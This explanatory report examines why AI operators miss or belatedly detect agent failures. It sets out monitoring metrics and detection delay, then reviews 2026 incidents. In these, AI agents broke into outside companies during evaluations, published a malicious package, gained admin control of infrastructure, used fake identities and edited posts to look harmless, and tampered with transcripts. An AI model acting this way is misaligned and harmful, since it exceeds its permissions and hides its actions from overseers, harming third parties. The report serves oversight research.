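# Why AI Operators Miss or Are Late to Notice Failures They Could Have Observed

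## What has to happen before a failure is noticed

AI monitoring means checking what an AI system does while it is in use. The organisation that runs the system, its operator, cannot rely only on tests before release, because they cover only some of the situations the system will meet and the same model may answer the same request differently when asked again. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" broadly to include any measurement after release, from data collection to repeated evaluation.

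Much of the current concern is with agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web. Each run can leave a transcript, a stored record of the model's instructions, written reasoning, actions and results. Operators therefore have a lot of evidence about what their agents do, but they still miss serious failures or find them late. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found an incident from the previous January in transcripts it already had.

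### Observable, recorded, monitored, understood

Four properties of a behaviour are easy to confuse here, and each can hold without the next.

A behaviour is observable if it leaves a trace that the operator records or could record, whether or not anyone looks. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists four places to look for such traces: the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts), its actions on the outside world, and the messages that AI systems send each other.

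Operators must also decide what to record. An operator that stores every action but discards the activations could have observed those activations but has no record of them. Records that look complete can also have gaps. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, because software environments had reset and runs had ended early. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites that estimate as one example of a gap in coverage.

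A recorded behaviour is monitored only if something reads the record. From here on, "monitor" means any automated check that reads a model's behaviour or internals and flags some of it. A high coverage figure for one kind of activity is little evidence that other kinds are monitored. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic lay outside its monitoring, but Charnock and colleagues point out that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the summer incident.

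Finally, an operator can store and check a trace without understanding it. Anthropic describes reading the chain of thought as useful but imperfect, since models do not always write out everything that affects their decisions. Activations are harder to understand. An operator can save every activation value and still face an interpretability gap, which is the part of a model's internal processing that available tools miss, describe wrongly, or describe with uncertainty.

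So an operator that logs everything has secured only the second property. The logs are still useful after an incident, because investigators can go back to a record that nobody read at the time. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the report behind the institute's summary, treats investigation after an incident as a separate activity from monitoring during use.

### The chain from behaviour to response

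Before an operator responds to a failure, seven things have to happen in order:

1. The behaviour occurs.
2. It leaves a trace in the operator's records.
3. The operator's system selects that trace for checking.
4. A monitor flags it.
5. A person reads the flag.
6. That person recognises a failure.
7. Someone acts.

If any step breaks down, the operator misses the failure, and if any step is slow, the response is delayed. If each of the six steps after the first succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 53% of failures get a response (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). A recurring failure is more likely to be caught, because each repetition is another chance to catch it. If the repetitions were also independent of each other, the probability of missing ten in a row would be about one in 2,000. So when an operator overlooks a repeated failure for weeks, the cause is probably the same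 step breaking down each time rather than bad luck.

An invented example illustrates such breaks. An online shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and later requests go to staff. After a change to its instructions, the agent starts refunding orders two or three months old whenever a customer keeps complaining. About 100 of its 10,000 weekly conversations now end in a refund outside policy, worth $60 on average.

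The example is plausible. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business has announced agents for this kind of work. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, published an IBM executive's account of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

A failure can go unnoticed because the log lacks the information needed to detect it. Suppose a shop's log records the amount of each refund but not the delivery date of the order. A monitor that relies on the log then can't distinguish a late refund from a proper one.

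Suppose instead that the log is complete, but the shop checks only conversations that customers rated badly. A customer who has just received money they were not owed gives five stars. The selection rule therefore excludes the conversations that matter, and checking more of the badly rated ones would not help. AI developers have selection gaps too. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found Anthropic's internal monitoring missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for evaluations it had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts, after the fact.

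The monitor may also check for the wrong thing. If it flags only refunds above $200, it will miss a stream of $60 refunds. Such rules often made sense when someone wrote them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, which covers an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, describes a common way for them to become outdated. After a model upgrade, the monitor keeps comparing the new model with the old one's behaviour until somebody updates the rules.

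Next, someone has to read what the monitor flags. The shop's monitor raises several hundred flags a week, and the one employee on the task gets through 50. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, chosen after automated filtering and summarising. The filtering may well pick the right 50, but Anthropic has not tested that stage extensively.

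The employee who does open one of the bad refunds finds a note from the agent calling it a goodwill gesture to a loyal customer. The $60 refund looks like kindness, so the employee closes the flag as a false alarm. Only a count across the week would show that the agent has in effect rewritten the policy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says human oversight is difficult partly because signals may drift over time, appear only in aggregate, or be scattered across parts of a system. The agent's note also misleads the employee. Help Net Security reports that reviewers of agent-written code tend to accept the explanation that comes with it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

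The last step is to act, but an employee who is sure that something is wrong may not know who is allowed to switch the agent off. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said it was unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly. In AI developers' public documents, the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw it.

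### Checking before or after the action

A monitor's timing affects what it can achieve. A blocking monitor checks an action before it is carried out and can stop it, while an offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards. In the shop, a blocking monitor could hold a refund before any money leaves, but an offline monitor that runs each night could only report that the money has gone. Similarly, Help Net Security notes that an offline risk score can arrive after staff have merged an agent's code changes.

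Blocking has its own drawbacks. A false alarm from an offline monitor takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas one from a blocking monitor denies or delays a refund that a customer is owed. A monitor can also block failures without anyone noticing them. If it stops 80 bad refunds a week and alerts nobody, the shop loses less money but still does not know that its agent has gone wrong. The blocking monitor that Anthropic built for its test environments in August 2026 therefore stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person when it flags an attempt to escape. Ending the task matters because most blocking monitors stop only single actions, and the agent can then try something else, as Pistillo and colleagues observe.

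### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the shop replaces its $200 rule with a better monitor, one that reads whole conversations. A week's results might look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund outside policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Nothing wrong | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Four terms describe this table:

- The base rate is how often the failure occurs among all cases: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
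- Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are misses.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures: 80 of 575, or about 14%.

Here 86% of the flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is 5%, because harmless conversations outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. People often mistake the false-positive rate for the share of flags that are wrong.

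A monitor that catches more failures usually also raises more false alarms. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared several monitors on runs of AI agents. A simple keyword monitor caught 44.7% of violations. A language model acting as judge caught 52.6% but also flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing the judge more context raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. The paper's own statistical monitor did much better, catching 94.7% of violations and flagging 11.8% of safe runs, but lowering its threshold for raising a flag still increased both detections and false alarms.

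An operator normally sees only the flags, not the whole table, and learns which flags are real only after people have read them. The 20 misses are unmarked among 9,425 conversations. A monitor that raises no flags is therefore hard to interpret, since the system could be healthy or the monitor could have no recall. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a daily check that raised no flags in twelve days on an agent system in real use. Its precision was zero divided by zero, so the paper rightly reports no figure for it.

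A monitor's recall also describes only part of the chain. If the shop's employee reads 50 of the 575 flags at random, about seven will be real. If the employee recognises half of those, the shop has identified three or four of the week's 100 bad refunds, although its monitor has a recall of 80%. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this end-to-end result directly, as the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Three or four recognised cases a week may be plenty for noticing a failure that repeats all week, but the shop would miss a one-off failure more than 96% of the time.

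### The four parts of detection delay

Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until someone responsible recognises it. It has three parts, each with a different cause and remedy. Time to flag runs from the start of the failure to the first flag, time to review runs from that flag until a person opens it, and time to recognise runs from then until someone responsible recognises the failure. Customers, regulators and anyone else affected face a further delay, the time to disclose, which runs from that recognition until the operator tells them.

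In the shop, the agent starts to misbehave on 1 June. The nightly monitor flags a bad refund on 2 June. The employee opens the flag on 9 June and dismisses it. On 14 July the finance team asks why refunds are up, and the head of customer service sees what has happened. The detection delay is 43 days, during which the shop makes about 610 bad refunds, totalling about $37,000. Time to flag is one day, time to review is seven days, and time to recognise is 35 days, so an instant monitor would have shortened the delay by at most one day. The shop informs the company that processes its payments on 4 August, 21 days after recognising the failure.

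Pistillo and colleagues divide the time slightly differently: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix. In an OpenAI case they cite, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. This division suits cases where the reviewer understands the flag, but it has no separate stage for the shop's longest delay, after a person had read the flag and before anyone knew there was a failure.

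Scheduled checks can limit the time to flag. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes a system in which people had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to detect past incidents. A check that runs every morning caps that delay at 24 hours, but only for the failures it catches. Time to review depends more on staffing, and it can lengthen suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read 50 a week. At that pace the last flag would wait almost two years, though they acknowledge that staff could work faster in an emergency.

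## How late recent AI incidents were found

In July 2026 three organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted against real computer systems or people. OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had attacked three outside organisations, and in August it found a fourth incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught agents trying to get malicious code into a public software project. In October Anthropic disclosed a smaller case, in which a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

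All of these incidents happened in testing or internal use. They all left records, but took from three days to more than six months to detect.

| Incident | Began (2026) | Record | What prompted discovery | Who noticed | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Transcripts | Gathering transcripts for outside investigators in August | Anthropic | 6 to 8 months |
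| Anthropic: attacks by three other Claude models | April for the earliest | Transcripts, network logs | A review that began on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July, with warning signs from May | Transcripts, agents' messages, security logs | A security alert on 19 July, then contact with Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days |
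| AISI: malicious code and fake identities | 25 July | Transcripts, network logs | A network alert on 28 July | AISI's security team | 3 days |
| Anthropic: false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | The police website's tip records | Anthropic's investigation of unintended actions | Anthropic | At most 81 days |

When Anthropic gives only the month of an incident, the delay is a range. The figure for Philadelphia is an upper limit because it counts up to the day Anthropic told the police, and Anthropic must have known before then.

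### Four incidents in Anthropic's transcripts

Anthropic's four attacks occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skill by asking a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environments Anthropic was using. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the data.

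In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

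Anyone who read either model's transcripts could have seen a problem without special tools, because the evidence was in plain English. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its chain of thought that the company was real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if it was on the real internet, then argued itself out of the worry. Operators also had time to step in, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

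Anthropic generally reviewed only samples of its evaluation transcripts, and it had no particular reason to search them for internet access because it thought there was none. In August Anthropic wrote that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the configuration was wrong, which is also why all four runs against the same company went unnoticed.

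OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months or more.

The victims had not reported the incidents either. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two organisations it could reach at first had not detected the activity. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, which limited the harm but did not lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic. Anthropic told the PyPI team about the incident after conducting its own review.

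The July review also missed the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. To publish quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked the set containing this incident. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. It disclosed this fourth incident on 9 September.

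### Why the first diagnosis changed

The cause of the failures was still unsettled after Anthropic recognised them. The company published its current diagnosis 47 days after identifying the first three incidents.

The July report called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. According to the report, Claude therefore treated the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise. On that account, the main remedy was to set up the tests properly.

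By 31 August, Anthropic had preliminarily described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment was firmer, finding both biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

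Three kinds of test lay behind the change for Mythos 5:

- Anthropic reran the model from chosen points in the transcript after editing the evidence in front of it. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own. They were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run.
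- Anthropic asked the model follow-up questions. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The reruns are the best evidence of the three because they measured what the model did. The separate copies had not seen the original prompt, which falsely said there was no internet access, so some of the difference could come from that missing context rather than from bias. Answers to follow-up questions are the same kind of evidence that originally misled Anthropic, and the model's answers were inconsistent. Analysis of its activations gave only weak support. The reruns show that the model's stated belief poorly explained its actions, but not that it knew all along that it was attacking real systems, since it did stop when the evidence left no room for doubt.

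The other two models needed different explanations. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it, and almost never questioned this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model had been one of the July report's reasons for cautious optimism, because it was the newest of the three and had stopped by itself. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

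The reported damage also grew. In July Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The operational diagnosis had some basis but was incomplete. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But sealing one environment doesn't change how the model tends to behave in others. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying those rates outside a simulation.

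Anthropic attributes the early mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. It was right to do so, because the affected organisations needed to know what had happened to their systems. But it could have published those facts in July and left the cause open, since the organisations did not need a theory of what Claude had believed.

### OpenAI's earlier warnings

Anthropic's monitoring had not flagged the company's incidents. OpenAI had several warnings, and people acted on some of them, but nobody connected the warnings in time.

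The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments but let them install software through an internal service called Artifactory. The agents used Artifactory first as a shared message board and then to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

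Agents had first used Artifactory as a message board on 12 May, during training. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes four occasions on which staff or security tools then noticed something:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
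- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked Artifactory out, another alert led responders to find that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the gaps it had found. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents were on the internet again.
- On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs shortly after it began investigating.

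The 27 June alert came within a day of the agents first gaining administrator control. People opened it and understood much of what they saw but decided not to act, so a faster or more sensitive monitor would have made little difference at that point. Eight days later, the response failed for a different reason. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its significance, although responders had identified one on 27 June. The leaders therefore treated the July compromise as a security hole to close, and the agents found another way through.

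Meanwhile, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Even the alert of 19 July came from agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the break-in, rather than from the intrusion at Hugging Face.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident separately. It had already replaced two of the credentials and come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

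The length of the delay depends on what counts as the failure. OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after the first break-in on 11 July, and about eight weeks after the team saw the behaviour that made the attack possible, in late May. The shorter delay relates to the harm to Hugging Face, but the longer one is a better measure of OpenAI's monitoring because it includes the time after some of its staff had seen the behaviour. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

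This chronology of who noticed what relies on OpenAI's own account. METR's review mainly covered what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and excluded OpenAI's investigation process. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Still, the account is more believable because much of it reflects badly on OpenAI, particularly the decision of 27 June.

The records were hard to use even after the event. METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts for the last visit. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and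 monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

### Three days at the AI Security Institute

AISI found its incident faster than the others. It was also running capture-the-flag exercises, with 122 runs across seven models, but it had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

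An alert led AISI staff to an agent running on Mythos 5 that had submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The agent had created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Staff learned the extent of the problem only when they reviewed the full set of runs, using automated scans and expert readers. They counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, the earliest on 25 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5. The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

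AISI does not present the three days as a monitoring success. Its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and it had no monitor built to follow the evaluation as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Someone outside AISI publicly challenged the code while the agent was still active, and the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. But AISI's investigation began with its own alert rather than a complaint.

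Delays in disclosure may also matter. Anthropic identified Mythos 5's attack through PyPI on 24 July, the day before the same model began to misbehave in AISI's tests. It reported the attack publicly on 30 July, two days after AISI's alert. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July had led Anthropic to halt its cybersecurity evaluations, but AISI's evaluation was still running a week later.

The AISI incident also makes a purely operational explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour harder to defend, because nobody had left the internet connection open by mistake. AISI reports that in some runs an error in its prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the task. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is still unsure to what extent they believed the scenario was fictional. Anthropic published its assessment of the transcripts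 on 23 October, 87 days after the alert.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out an assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates to 7 October. As with the PyPI package, the filtering prevented further harm but did not alert anyone to the AI system responsible.

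Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip. Neither news report gives the date Anthropic discovered the tip, so they don't show whether it was slow to notice or slow to tell the police. Its July review could not have caught the tip, because the review covered only cybersecurity evaluations and the tip came from an ordinary browsing task.

Anthropic disclosed the case along with several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some of them, Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or had reached data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents and says their real-world impact was minimal. That is probably fair for the tip, since no investigator read it. The case is still useful for studying how failures are noticed, because it involved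 an everyday action, filling in a web form, and no attack that a security tool might have flagged.

In September, OpenAI released six further reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models. Fortune does not say when the behaviour began or when it was discovered, so the reports add to the number of known incidents but not to the evidence on delay.

### What the test settings mean for public products

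All the incidents in the table affected real outsiders, but none came from a chatbot or coding tool in public use. Anthropic's four attacks happened in evaluations that a partner had built, OpenAI's in its own evaluations, and AISI's in a government evaluation. The Philadelphia tip is one of the cases that Anthropic reports from its evaluations and internal use. The best-known slow discoveries in public products, the quality regressions of 2025, involved a different kind of failure, in which the models' answers got worse.

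The frequency of attacks in these tests is a poor guide to their frequency in products. Developers had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found, in this one test, that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

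It is unclear whether delays would be shorter in public products. A well-monitored product might have shorter delays, because both companies had monitored these evaluations less closely than some other work, such as their internal coding agents. But failures should be easier to notice in a test in other ways, because the operator sets the task, knows roughly what a normal run looks like and has no customers whose privacy limits what it can read. Even with these advantages, the operators took days or months to notice the failures.

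### Incidents that nobody has found yet

The delays in the table probably understate how long such failures go unnoticed. A failure can be listed only after someone has found it, a limitation statisticians call right truncation. Any listed failure that began recently must therefore have been found quickly, and failures from the same period that take longer to find are not yet on the list.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten failures begin on the first day of every month for a year. Operators find five of each ten after one month and the other five after ten months, so the true average delay is 5.5 months. On 1 January of the following year, someone lists every failure found so far. The list includes all 60 of the quick discoveries but only 15 of the slow ones, those from January to March. The average delay on the list is 2.8 months, about half the true figure,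 because the 45 missing failures are all slow ones. If the number of failures grows during the year, as it may when companies run more agents, the list will miss a larger share of the slow ones and its average will be even further below the true figure.

This happened to Anthropic's own list within weeks. On 30 July the list had three incidents, and the longest had gone unnoticed for less than four months. In August Anthropic found another that had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

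The delays also depend on when somebody happened to search. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and took about three or four months to find because Anthropic only looked in July, after an announcement by OpenAI prompted it to. Without the announcement, the transcripts might have stayed unread for much longer, so the measured delay is closer to a minimum than to a typical result of Anthropic's monitoring at the time.

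Some incidents are missing from public lists because companies found them but did not publish an account. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. A company has less reason to write a public report about an agent that it stopped within minutes, so published cases may over-represent slow discoveries among the failures that companies know about. That could raise the average delay on a public list, which would still omit failures that nobody has noticed.

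No one knows how many incidents remain undiscovered. Anthropic's wider search is the best evidence that its records do not contain many more attacks as severe as the four it found. But the search covered only one company, and it began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed failures that left no such signs. AISI is still auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

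A fairer estimate would use only failures that began long enough ago for even the slow ones to have been discovered. It is too early to do that for failures that began in the summer of 2026. An incident that began in July and took as long to find as Anthropic's January case would be discovered between the end of December 2026 and the end of March 2027.

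## Choosing what to check and when to raise an alarm

An operator setting up a monitor has to choose its coverage and its threshold. Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that gets checked. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises a flag. Even a good monitor can't catch a failure in activity that it doesn't check. When it does check the activity, it can still miss the failure if the threshold is too high, and if the threshold is too low, the operator can overlook the failure among thousands of false alarms.

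Coverage was the main problem in Anthropic's four attacks, since nobody had read the transcripts.

### Why records go unread

Rao and colleagues asked people who build, run and study AI systems what makes the systems hard to monitor. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Their report divides monitoring into six categories. The last column of the table below applies each category to the invented online shop whose agent gives refunds.

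| Category | Question | What the shop might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether refunds follow the 30-day policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages, slow replies, missing log entries |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether customers understand why the agent refused them |
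| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Customers tricking the agent into paying |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Consumer and data-protection law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers get refunds less often |

Operational and compliance monitoring came up least in both the workshops and the papers. Participants also said that many organisations do not check whether users are breaking their terms of service. These findings indicate what practitioners worry about, but they do not measure how much monitoring companies do.

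The attacks of 2026, which AI systems carried out, fit the six categories poorly. The security category mostly covers attacks on an AI system and misuse of it, although Rao and colleagues also include deceptive behaviour by the system. The attacking systems were also still in testing, while the report covers systems only after they go into at least partial use. An operator that used the table as a checklist could have filled in every row without monitoring its test environments.

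In the spring of 2026, Anthropic put a great deal of work into containing and monitoring its internal agents. It later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", although it did monitor some high-risk evaluations, including in real time.

Cost is one reason for such gaps. If a second model reads everything an agent reads and writes, the operator pays to run both. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agent. Long tasks are especially expensive to check. For example, the transcripts of the attacks by Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 contain about 1,900 and 2,100 actions.

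Privacy also limits what an operator can read. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers not to share their data. Some tools avoid this problem by reporting only general patterns of use. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Such reports are poorly suited to catching rare failures, because a single harmful conversation in a million will not show up in a general summary.

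Records also go unread when several companies share a system. The company that develops a model, the company that hosts it and the company that builds a product on it each see only part of what happens. The developer may not learn how people use its model unless the company that deployed it monitors that use and passes the information on. Keeping more records is not enough to solve this. Anthropic acknowledges that both it and Irregular could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly in the case of the attacks that took place in Irregular's test environments.

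Anthropic also gives a reason unrelated to money or law. A test range may look low-risk because the companies in it are fictional. But if the range is open to the internet, a model can reach real systems outside it. Anthropic assumed the range was sealed, and a search for internet access would have shown that it was not.

A widely used way of setting priorities could lead to the same mistake. Partnership on AI recommends deciding how much monitoring an agent needs from three factors:

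- the stakes of its actions, which are high if it handles financial data or can alter critical code;
- their reversibility, which is low for payments, deletions and sent messages;
- the agent's affordances, meaning what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

This is a sensible way to allocate a limited budget, and it would give the shop's refund agent much higher priority than an agent that writes product descriptions. But the framework lists working in a sandboxed or test environment as an example of reversible action, which is true only while the sandbox contains the agent. Operators using the framework should rate an agent by what it could do if the containment failed, at least until someone has checked it.

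### A gap that nobody chose

Operators can also lose coverage by accident. Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, which detect and stop prohibited text, to prevent its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could have kept out people who might seek such weapons.

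The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It switched off blocking, as intended, but also switched off the logging of flags, so Anthropic had no record of what the classifiers would have caught. Staff saw no flags for eleven months, which is also what they would have seen if 50,000 people had asked nothing dangerous in that time.

The conversation logs had survived, and according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan them. People then audited 62 conversations that the scan had marked as high-risk, excluding those from authorised testing, and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. How reassuring this is depends on how many dangerous conversations the scan missed.

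A simple check would have found the gap much earlier. An operator can compare the number of exchanges the system handled each day with the number the classifier scored, and investigate any difference. Nobody has to judge whether a conversation is harmful, but the operator needs to list every route into the model, because a route missing from the list will be missing from both counts.

### What a random sample can find

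When an operator cannot check everything, it often checks a random sample. The chance that the sample misses a failure is easy to calculate. Suppose k transcripts show the failure and reviewers read a fraction f of all transcripts, chosen at random. Each bad transcript stays out of the sample with probability 1 − f, so the chance of seeing none of them is

(1 − f)^k

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. If all seven had been in the pool and reviewers had read 1% of it, the chance of seeing none of them would have been 0.99⁷, or about 93%. The table gives the chance of missing every run in other cases.

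| Share read | 1 bad transcript | 7 bad transcripts | 300 bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 48% | Almost 0% |
| 35% | 65% | 5% | Almost 0% |

A random check of 1% of runs will very likely find a failure that has happened 300 times, but will almost certainly miss one that has happened only once. Three of Anthropic's four incidents each occurred in a single run.

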